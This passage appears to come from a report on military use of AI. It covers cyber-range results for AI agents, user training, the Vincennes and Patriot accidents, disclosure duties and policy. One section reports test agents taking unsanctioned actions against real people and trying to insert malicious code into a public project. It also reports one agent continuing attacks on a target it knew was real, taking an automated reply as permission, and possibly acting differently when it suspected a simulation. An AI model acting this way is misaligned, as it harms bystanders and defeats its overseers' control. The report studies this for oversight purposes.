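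A failed run can also leave a lot of damage behind. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the seven failures averaged about 18. On a live network, each failure would have left a half-finished intrusion that someone could discover.

The early ranges were small, undefended networks on which the agent already had a foothold. Zero Energy is harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network had no security staff or AI responding to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*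 (2026). The tests therefore show that an agent can reach its goal, but give very little evidence of whether it can do so unnoticed, which may matter more in a military operation. Timing is also uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and its median run over fifteen, a wide spread for anyone coordinating it with other forces.

### Half the time and four times in five

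Testers often sum up an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI uses an 80% success rate. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed that often at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test and the model stays within a fixed computing budget. Other published horizons use 50%, which gives a longer and more impressive figure.

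The 80% length depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it cannot be calculated from the 50% length alone. A common model sets the success rate on a task of length *t* at 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% length and *k* is the steepness. Here are three imaginary agents that all complete four-hour tasks half the time.

| Steepness *k* | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
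|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

The last column extrapolates a long way with the formula, but a commander about to deploy an agent on a live network probably wants something close to 99%. AISI could not determine the steepness for the strongest models in its May tests because only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and the models solved nearly all of them.

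A 50% success rate can also describe two different patterns of failure. If an agent succeeds half the time at every task, trying again helps. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, trying again is useless, and the commander needs to know which tasks it can solve. GPT-5.5's results on the six longest tasks look more like the second case. It solved five of them every time within the computing budget. On the sixth, a bigger budget helped more than another attempt, because the model solved it every time once AISI removed the limit.

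### Agents that went outside their scope

Success rates don't measure what an agent does while attempting a task. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that agents under test had acted against people and systems outside the exercise. In each case, the people in charge had misunderstood something about the test, the agent or both.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The overall rate of 8% is misleading because Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. The most serious action was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected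 the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI knew that the agents had internet access. It assumed that they would use it to download tools, and that well-trained models did not need an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. It judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as the models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where the prompt was correct. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

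A simpler mistake caused Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, both thought the test machines were cut off from the internet. They told the models so, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. OpenAI has described the same kind of error in tests that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic then made a second mistake, about why the models had done it. In July it said they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, because the models had written this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and regretted relying on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the network was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. In July the company had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped when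 it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns that model kept attacking. A commander who reads an agent's log after an incident could make both mistakes by accepting the agent's stated reasons and treating one good outcome as typical.

AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra took place entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. AISI warned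 that Astra may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation.

A buyer could easily have misjudged GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, rates Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the card also describes outside tests in which Astra attacked simulated bystanders, and that the launch announcement left these findings out. Both results can be true, because a model may stay within its scope in ordinary programming work but exceed it when a difficult attack stalls.

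All these models ran without the safeguards that come with the public versions, so the rates do not apply to ordinary customers. They may be more relevant to armed forces, because a unit whose job is to attack networks may need those safeguards removed to do its work.

### Questions to settle before release

Before an agent goes onto a live network, its commander should have answers to these questions from the operators and testers:

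- Which exact version did the testers run, and with what tools, time limit and computing budget? If the unit will use anything different, who has repeated the test?
- How many runs succeeded, out of how many, and what state did the failed runs leave the network in?
- Did the test network have defenders who were looking for the agent?
- What can the agent reach? Someone should have tried this from the agent's own machine instead of trusting the network diagram.
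- Do its instructions list what is out of scope as well as what is in scope, and what did it do in tests when the permitted route was blocked?
- When it asks for permission, which person answers, and does it wait if nobody does?
- Which services may a defensive agent never cut off without a person's approval?
- What record, kept outside the agent's control, will confirm or contradict its report?
- Who can stop it, how much can it do before they react, and what keeps running after they have stopped it?

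## The view that trained users are the main safeguard

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expect military AI to keep failing in the field however much its makers improve it. They therefore consider users who can recognise those failures the most important safeguard. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes people as "the last line of defense" against inappropriate or unlawful use of decision support systems. It also supports technical improvements, but all five of its recommendations concern people and organisations.

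*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. For those who see trained users as the main safeguard, a human decision protects against errors only to the extent that the person can spot them in the time left.

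### Questions and precautions for commanders

Probasco and colleagues group a commander's questions under scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope means the tasks and conditions a system is suited to. Distribution shift or a change of user can take a system outside its scope. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice a missing warning sign or a hallucination. Chatbots are especially easy to misuse in this way because they seem able to help with anything.

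Trained users can ask whether the training data supports the system's conclusions, how it was collected and how often it is updated. A single sensor can flood the system with readings from one area, leading both people and software to rely too much on that sensor. Some events are also too rare for a model to learn from. A model meant to predict uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases, so traditional intelligence analysis may do better.

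The third group of questions is about the person and the machine as one system with its own strengths and weaknesses. Language models can produce made-up reasons for a recommendation that fit what the user expects, and research that Probasco and colleagues cite found that such explanations make people more likely to accept bad advice. Organisations can add to the problem by cutting staff when a tool speeds up the work, which may leave nobody with time to check its output.

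The report recommends five precautions:

- The commander decides when, where and under what conditions a unit may use the system, and can withdraw permission. The US Navy already does this with its Close-in Weapons System, a gun that can fire by itself but does so only under strict conditions.
- Operators learn in the classroom and through practice. Those involved in lethal decisions may also have to pass an examination before their unit commander qualifies them.
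- Leaders regularly certify that the whole unit can use the system as its commander intends, because the conditions of use keep changing.
- Each unit has a "Responsible AI officer", similar to a weapons safety officer, who advises operators and reports problems.
- That officer records system failures and user mistakes in a central collection that other units can search. The armed forces should publish at least some of these reports.

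### What the courses would contain

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require that operators, commanders and the technical staff who maintain AI systems be trained in how the systems fail and how to limit the damage. They also warn that operators who keep deferring to a machine may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, a problem known as deskilling.

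Neither publication sets out a syllabus. Combining their proposals with the failure modes and error rates described earlier gives two rather different courses.

| Subject | Operators | Commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Spot warning signs, such as flags clustering on one background, undated database entries, or answers that change with the wording of the question | Know which conditions make the tool unreliable and when to suspend its use |
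| Error rates | Check confidence scores against outcomes and estimate how many flags are right at the local base rate | Weigh the harm of a wrong strike against that of a missed target, and ask which version the testers used and where |
| Scope | Know which tasks testers have covered and refuse to use the tool for others | Distinguish predictable quantities, such as an aircraft's range, from an enemy's next decision |
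| Bias | Practise on cases where the tool is wrong and on cases where the operator's own hunch is wrong | Notice when speed, staff cuts or a favourite plan discourage people from checking |
| Working without the tool | Do the task by hand often enough to stay competent | Keep enough people and time in the plan to carry on if the tool fails |
| Final test | Find faults that nobody has announced | Question a confident but wrong recommendation during an exercise |

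Technical staff would need a third course, on detecting tampering and on changes in the data that could make earlier test results invalid.

### The Vincennes in 1988

Much of the case for training rests on two accidents. In the first, on 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft and displayed their speed and altitude, but the crew had to identify them.

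The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor checking identification signals picked up a code that US intelligence associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was set to the airfield area and did not automatically follow the plane he had selected. He reported that the plane was an F-14, and the crew entered that into the system. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, another sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its two airports were in different time zones.

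A petty officer then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later explained, "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he considered reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

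These details come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories contradicted the ship's recordings. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought that fatigue and stress best explained the false reports. He also accepted that "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject data that doesn't fit, might have played a part.

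The crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the pressure of battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to sit beside him as his adviser, and the less experienced officer who took over the vacant post had learned the job only by doing it. Crist thought this change had removed a check on the reports.

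It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not determined the outcome. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, so the crew would still have treated it as possibly hostile. Both men concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably given the information he had.

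### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In the second case, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 one battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and both crew members died. On 2 April another battery's system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were against enemy missiles, and the other two, 18% of the total, were these shoot-downs.

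The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Around 60 Patriot units may have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. Yet the units used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, and the Army had taught their crews to trust the software.

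Hawley found that tests before the war had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and tactics did not reflect the test results. Crews practised routine drills instead of difficult decisions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

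Better crews could not have fixed every problem. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Patriot units also had weak links to other radars and could be left to judge a target almost alone. The British ultimately blamed a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

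| Source of the problem | Vincennes | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An officer passed on reports without checking them, and another had learned his post only on the job | Crews learned to trust the software and did not learn about its known errors |
| Display | The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending | The Defense Science Board judged the displays a poor match for the conditions of the war |
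| Doctrine and organisation | Standing instructions treated every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" | Firing was largely automatic, and inexperienced people held key posts |
| Software and equipment | The identification equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically | The software took aircraft for missiles, and identification signals often failed |

The Vincennes may also have had a software problem. According to a popular history, Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about the airliner using a track number that the computer had reassigned to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. If that is right, the answer he received was accurate but described the jet instead of the airliner.

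The lessons from the accidents also differ. The Patriot crews showed automation bias when they followed a wrong classification. On the Vincennes, the altitude data was right, but people relied on a colleague's report instead of checking it. A course that only taught crews to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot operators, but it would not have led the Vincennes officers to check their screens. Those officers needed to know that the altitude reading deserved far more trust than an identification code received once.

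### Better users or better systems

Critics of this view can cite the same accidents as evidence for better design. Crowe recommended studying ways to show on the Vincennes's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to keep switching between displays. Such a change would help every crew, while training has to start again whenever people change jobs. Crowe also considered it impossible to double-check every piece of information in the heat of battle. If he was right, a rule telling officers to verify everything would fail in combat.

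Hawley similarly warns against putting too much blame on Patriot's operators. Over 25 years, the system had gradually changed from one that people controlled by hand to one whose automatic decisions they supervised. Its designers had paid little attention to which tasks the automation left to people, or whether people could do them. Commanders, trainers and software engineers had created many of the conditions for the accidents years earlier.

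Defenders of training can reply that soldiers have to fight with the systems they have. Patriot's misclassifications and the poor identification system were known before the war but had not been fixed when it began. Even after the accidents, the Defense Science Board expected the move to a successor system to continue until about 2015. In the meantime, a crew that knew its software could mistake an aircraft for a missile might at least have looked for confirmation before firing. Crist wrote that on the Vincennes, a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the altitude increasing.

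The specialists who studied Patriot recommended changing both the system and the training. Hawley wanted the Army to redesign the division of work between people and software and to train more expert crews. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and training exercises to include "unbriefed surprises", events that crews haven't been warned about.

This is a stronger position than treating training as the main safeguard. The accidents show that poorly prepared users can be dangerous, but they are weak evidence that well-prepared users would make up for poor design. Training also depends on what instructors are told. Instructors could have taught Patriot crews about the misclassifications only if someone had given them the test results. This supports the view that makers owe users a full account of a system's limits. Experiments, covered in a later section, are a better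 guide than two accidents to how much training changes what people do.

### Judging people and machines together

If training and design can't be separated, a commander might judge the whole arrangement instead, as Pfaff (2026) proposes in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph. He accepts that past reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting a tool when people can check its output, for example by comparing a suspected tank with the image. A recommended plan is harder to judge because it may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed by luck.

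He therefore asks how well the people, models, data and procedures together fit the environment in which they work. He distinguishes three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit is how well the system selects and presents what matters. It should be accurate and understandable, show its uncertainty, and avoid burying people in detail. It should also not need so much data traffic that the enemy can find it by its radio signals.
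- Inferential fit is how well people and machines together explain what they see. If armoured vehicles are unusually far apart, they may be trying to avoid detection, staging a feint or protecting something nearby. The staff would score each explanation on how well it accounts for the evidence, agrees with what they already know and helps the commander decide.
- Output and adaptive fit is how good the resulting decisions are, and how well the people and the system learn from what happens next. Learning may mean changing the goal as well as the method.

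Staffs would repeat the scoring in every decision cycle and watch for a decline. By these standards, the Vincennes had poor representational fit, because the correct altitude was available on board but not on the screens its senior officers were watching. Patriot had poor adaptive fit, because years of test results did not change how crews trained and fought.

The F1 score, one of the suggested measures, is easy to calculate. It combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real targets found, and is low if either is low. For the imaginary detector in the section on targeting, the score is 0.26 in the district with few military objects and 0.86 at the front line, although accuracy is about 95% in both places.

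Most of the other measures depend on human judgment. Pfaff concedes that one of them, how far an explanation helps a commander act, may be subjective because it depends on how much risk the commander accepts. He also says nobody can fully assess a decision's quality until someone has carried it out. His method may therefore help a unit notice that a system is getting worse, but it can't replace error rates measured before first use.

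Another measure, "cognitive resonance", could reward the wrong behaviour. Pfaff borrows this score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A chatbot that praises every plan would score well. Pfaff wants soldiers to challenge the output of machines, and he warns that judging it by a user's experience can reinforce bias. A unit that measured resonance would also have to measure how often the system corrected users who were wrong.

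Reliable systems pose a further problem for training. Pfaff's commentary *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Operators who rarely see an error stop paying attention and lose practice, so they are least ready when the system eventually fails. Exercises would have to include more faults than operators meet in normal work.

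Sharing the thinking between people and machines also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Pfaff argues that commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if the law holds them to what they should have known, but that an opaque machine can become an excuse for human failure if the law holds them only to what they could have known. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That would settle who answers for a mistake, but holding that person responsible would be fair only if they had enough training.

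### Training today

At least one US agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has started to qualify its AI users. Probasco and colleagues call its Responsible AI Training program an early leader in qualification and certification.

The Pentagon as a whole has been slower to work out who needs AI skills. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had identified some jobs that involve AI work but had not made anyone responsible for finishing the task. The remaining work included marking AI jobs in personnel databases and developing a qualification program, and neither had a timetable. As a result, the department could not say which positions required AI skills or how many people with those skills it would need, according to an undated summary by FEDweek. The department generally agreed with the GAO's recommendations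 and may have acted on them since. The audit concerned the AI workforce, which includes specialists such as computer scientists, so the department could fill all those jobs and still leave ordinary users untrained.

A 40-hour course for each of Maven's more than 100,000 users would take about 2,000 working years in total. Users would have to repeat some of it whenever an update changed how the system fails. The time required is one reason to reserve the most demanding examinations for people involved in lethal decisions, as Probasco and colleagues suggest, and to give the far larger number of chatbot users something shorter.

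## The view that makers owe users a full account of limits

Instructors can teach only the limits they have been told about. The makers of an AI system know things that its users cannot easily find out, such as what the training data left out and which tests the system failed during development. Under engineering ethics, makers must pass this knowledge on even if the customer never asks.

### Engineering as an experiment on people

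The argument goes back to *Ethics in Engineering*, a 1983 textbook in which Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger compared engineering to an experiment. Engineers who release a new product know only part of what it will do, and they learn the rest from what happens to the people it affects. Those people resemble the subjects of a medical trial, except that they often don't know they are in one. Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers should need their informed consent, as doctors do with trial subjects.

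The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have only limited experience of it in use. By this test, a new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Even a targeting platform that is several years old becomes experimental again each time its makers replace the model inside.

In Martin and Schinzinger's account, an individual's consent counts if the person gives it freely, is competent to decide, and has received, in an understandable form, the information a rational person would want. Often nobody can say in advance who will be at risk, and for this van de Poel quotes two other conditions from their textbook. The information must have been shared widely, and a group with the same interests, concerns and exposure as the people at risk must have consented on their behalf.

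A commander comes closest to meeting these conditions. She can usually decline to use a tool, or allow it only in daylight, and her training makes her competent to decide. But she may lack the information she needs. She is also less free to decline if her force has moved all its targeting onto one platform, because she then has few alternatives.

A soldier has far less choice. An infantryman whose route depends on a mine detector is not allowed to refuse a lawful order because the software is unreliable. Volunteers accept the general risks of war when they enlist, but that can hardly cover a fault in their own side's equipment that the maker knew about and kept quiet. Information still helps a soldier who cannot refuse. If he knows that the detector misses plastic mines, he can keep to the tracks of the vehicle ahead.

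Nobody asks a civilian who lives beside a suspected missile launcher whether she accepts the risk from military AI. Warning her would often warn the enemy too, and nobody knows in advance which civilians the software will endanger. It is also hard to think of anyone who could consent for her. The commander's lawyer applies the law of war but doesn't share her risk, and her own government may be the one under attack.

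Her case shows why van de Poel finds informed consent too narrow a test for new technology. If every person at risk had to agree, each would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Martin and Schinzinger don't make clear whether the representative group must be unanimous. A majority vote would avoid the veto, but van de Poel doubts that it would still amount to informed consent. He prefers to start from broader principles of medical ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just.

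Consent therefore can't be the general test for military AI. But makers must still inform users, and this matters more when the people at risk haven't consented. Civilians cannot refuse the risk, so their safety depends partly on whether the commander knows how often the software mistakes a bus for a launcher.

### What the professional codes require

Professional codes turn this argument into duties for individual engineers. The table compares the codes of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

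| Duty | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | The same duty in almost the same words | The public good is "always the primary consideration" |
| Honest claims | Write truthful reports that include all relevant information | Be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates" | Fully disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties" |
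| Risk analysis | No separate duty, but engineers must tell clients when they expect a project to fail | "Disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public" | Evaluate systems thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks" |
| Warning when overruled | Notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | No set procedure, but members must not retaliate against people who report violations | Report risks, and consider whistleblowing if leaders do not act |

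The ACM code comes closest to requiring a full account of limits, and it calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. The NSPE code is the most specific about what engineers must do when someone overrules their judgment and endangers life or property. An engineer at an AI company might still struggle to follow it, because it is not obvious which authority is the appropriate one to notify about a classified targeting tool, and telling the wrong person may be a crime.

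These codes also bind individuals, not companies, and many AI developers belong to none of these bodies. The codes are good evidence of what engineers consider decent practice, but a commander can't rely on them to get the test results.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger is the standard example of engineers' knowledge failing to reach the people in charge. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA managers by teleconference that the rubber rings in the booster joints might not seal properly in the cold. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, and the overnight forecast was far colder.

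Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers broke off to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch over the objections of its own engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent trouble with the seals, Thiokol's first recommendation, or its engineers' continuing opposition. Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in 1985 and then waived it flight after flight. People a few levels below the officials had the warnings in writing.

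The engineers' own presentation also left out the flights without seal damage. The flights with damage included both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission added the other flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones. Similarly, a commander cannot tell from a list of known mistakes where a detector is weakest, unless the maker also reports how many images it tested in each condition.

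Information about an AI tool's limits may have to pass through even more people. A test engineer tells a product manager, who briefs a sales team. The sales team answers questions from a contracting officer, who may never meet the unit that uses the tool. Anyone in this chain can leave out a caveat, as OpenAI did in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

### From principle to policy

US policy places most of the duty on the armed forces instead of the makers. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for data sources and design documents that people can audit. The principle doesn't define "appropriate", so two officials could reasonably disagree about whether a two-hour briefing is enough.

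The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats these principles and applies them to AI in weapons. It requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to show the system's status, and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. An interface like this tells operators how to work the weapon and stop it, but the passage doesn't mention error rates, so a weapon could comply without showing any. The directive deals with failure mainly by requiring realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and monitoring to identify when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for new tests.

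The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it excludes cyber agents and decision support software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that waits for a person's approval might still fall outside the extended definition.

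Britain's rules are broader, covering AI across defence and not only in weapons. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, to put its 2022 ethical principles into practice. The principle of "understanding" requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways of achieving it. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the American version. The ministry may have revised the document since.

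The American documents differ in force. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text, including the five principles, is still the version to follow.

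OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, also listed the directive and the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy among existing guidelines. A 2021 Pentagon memo with six tenets for responsible AI has less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of ten AI projects, said it is "not a department instruction". Officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

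NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, which it defines as able to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It also orders a curriculum that covers AI's limitations. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The same passage bars companies from disabling such systems, a sensitive subject after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions. The rule on modifications could also ensure that units hear about updates that make their test results out of date.

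Since 8 September 2026, a more specific traceability rule has required Pentagon teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. With a similar record for a targeting platform, an operator could see which model drew the box around a possible target on her screen.

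### A system card for defence

A system card for defence should serve an operator with ten minutes before a mission and a commander who must decide whether to allow the tool at all, whereas a card for a commercial model has to serve researchers, regulators and customers at once. The defence card should describe one version of one system. Here is a short card for an imaginary detector.

| Item | Heron 3.2 |
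|---|---|
| Version | Released 4 May 2026. These results do not apply to any other version. |
| Approved use | Suggests military vehicles in drone video for an analyst to check. It cannot tell who is in a vehicle or whether civilians are nearby. |
| Training data | 410,000 images, 85% from two temperate regions, the latest from November 2025. |
| Test | A government laboratory labelled 6,000 objects, of which 600 were military vehicles. |
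| Clear daylight | Found 446 of 480 military vehicles (93%). Wrongly flagged 86 of 4,320 other objects (2%). |
| Dusk | Found 97 of 120 military vehicles (81%). Wrongly flagged 65 of 1,080 other objects (6%). |
| Share of flags that are right if 1 object in 100 is military | Daylight 32%, dusk 12%. |
| Confidence scores | In the daylight test, 91% of flags with scores of 90 or above were right. |
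| Known failure modes | Takes lorries carrying pipes for missile launchers. Misses vehicles under netting. Labels that change from frame to frame are a warning sign. |
| Not tested | Snow, smoke, decoys, and drones flying above 3,000 metres. |
| If it fails | Check flags against radar or a recent photograph. The unit's AI officer can suspend use and must report the fault to the maker. |
| Changes since 3.1 | Fewer false alarms in daylight. Finds fewer vehicles at dusk (81%, down from 86%). |

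An operator can use this card without knowing anything about neural networks. On a dusk flight over a district where one object in 100 is military, she should expect about one flag in eight to be right. Her commander could wait for morning, when about one flag in three would be right, or require a second source. The counts also let them judge how precise the percentages are. The dusk test included only 120 military vehicles, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 88%.

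The line on confidence scores could mislead her if the card left out how the laboratory ran the test. In that test, one object in ten was military. If only one in 100 is military and the error rates stay the same, flags with scores of 90 or above will be right about 48% of the time, down from 91% in the test.

A card for a cyber agent would need different entries, which could cover the questions its commander has to settle before releasing it. A platform such as Maven would also need a card for the whole system. If three parts from three companies each work correctly 95% of the time and fail independently, all three work correctly at once only about 86% of the time, and no single company's card would contain that figure.

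### What US vendors have to disclose

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance with standard language for AI contracts, covering the documents a vendor may have to hand over. The guidance implements the OMB memo and President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", so its aim is to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral. That aim overlaps only partly with telling a commander where a system fails.

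ExecutiveGov reports that the OMB memo directs agencies to ask vendors of language models for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a card describing the model, system or data. The cards must cover the training process, steps to reduce risk, and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies may also ask about training, evaluations and changes made by other companies. Under the Pentagon's version, officials may also ask about content moderation and safeguards, depending on a system's use and risk. Those details could help a unit predict when a model will refuse a lawful request.

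How much a vendor must disclose depends on the contract. Compliance with the order and the memo is mandatory, but parts of the Pentagon may adapt the standard language to the complexity and risk of each purchase, MeriTalk reports. Agencies are to identify which disclosure terms are material to payment and which would be grounds for termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

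A vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules. That may be reasonable for a biased answer in a personnel office, but a unit that finds a dangerous fault needs a much faster way to reach the maker. At the pace of Operation Epic Fury, US forces would strike about 7,000 targets in the three weeks a vendor has to respond.

The templates leave other gaps for military users. The memo's requirements cover language models, and agencies need only consider similar requirements for other AI, so the maker of an image detector like Heron might have to disclose nothing. Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to language models they get free under an open-source license, though OMB tells them to check such models. Even for the models covered, a general accuracy score doesn't show how often a model invents facts about an obscure village.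 The memo also says that models "shall acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, as Government Executive (2025) reports. This is closer to what an analyst needs, but a model can express doubt about correct answers and still give false ones without any warning.

Contracting officers may also lack the experience to tailor the terms well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. None of the four systematically collected lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked, though all agreed to start. The OMB guidance expires on 11 December 2027, which may be about when those lessons become available.

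### Secrecy, unread documents and unknown limits

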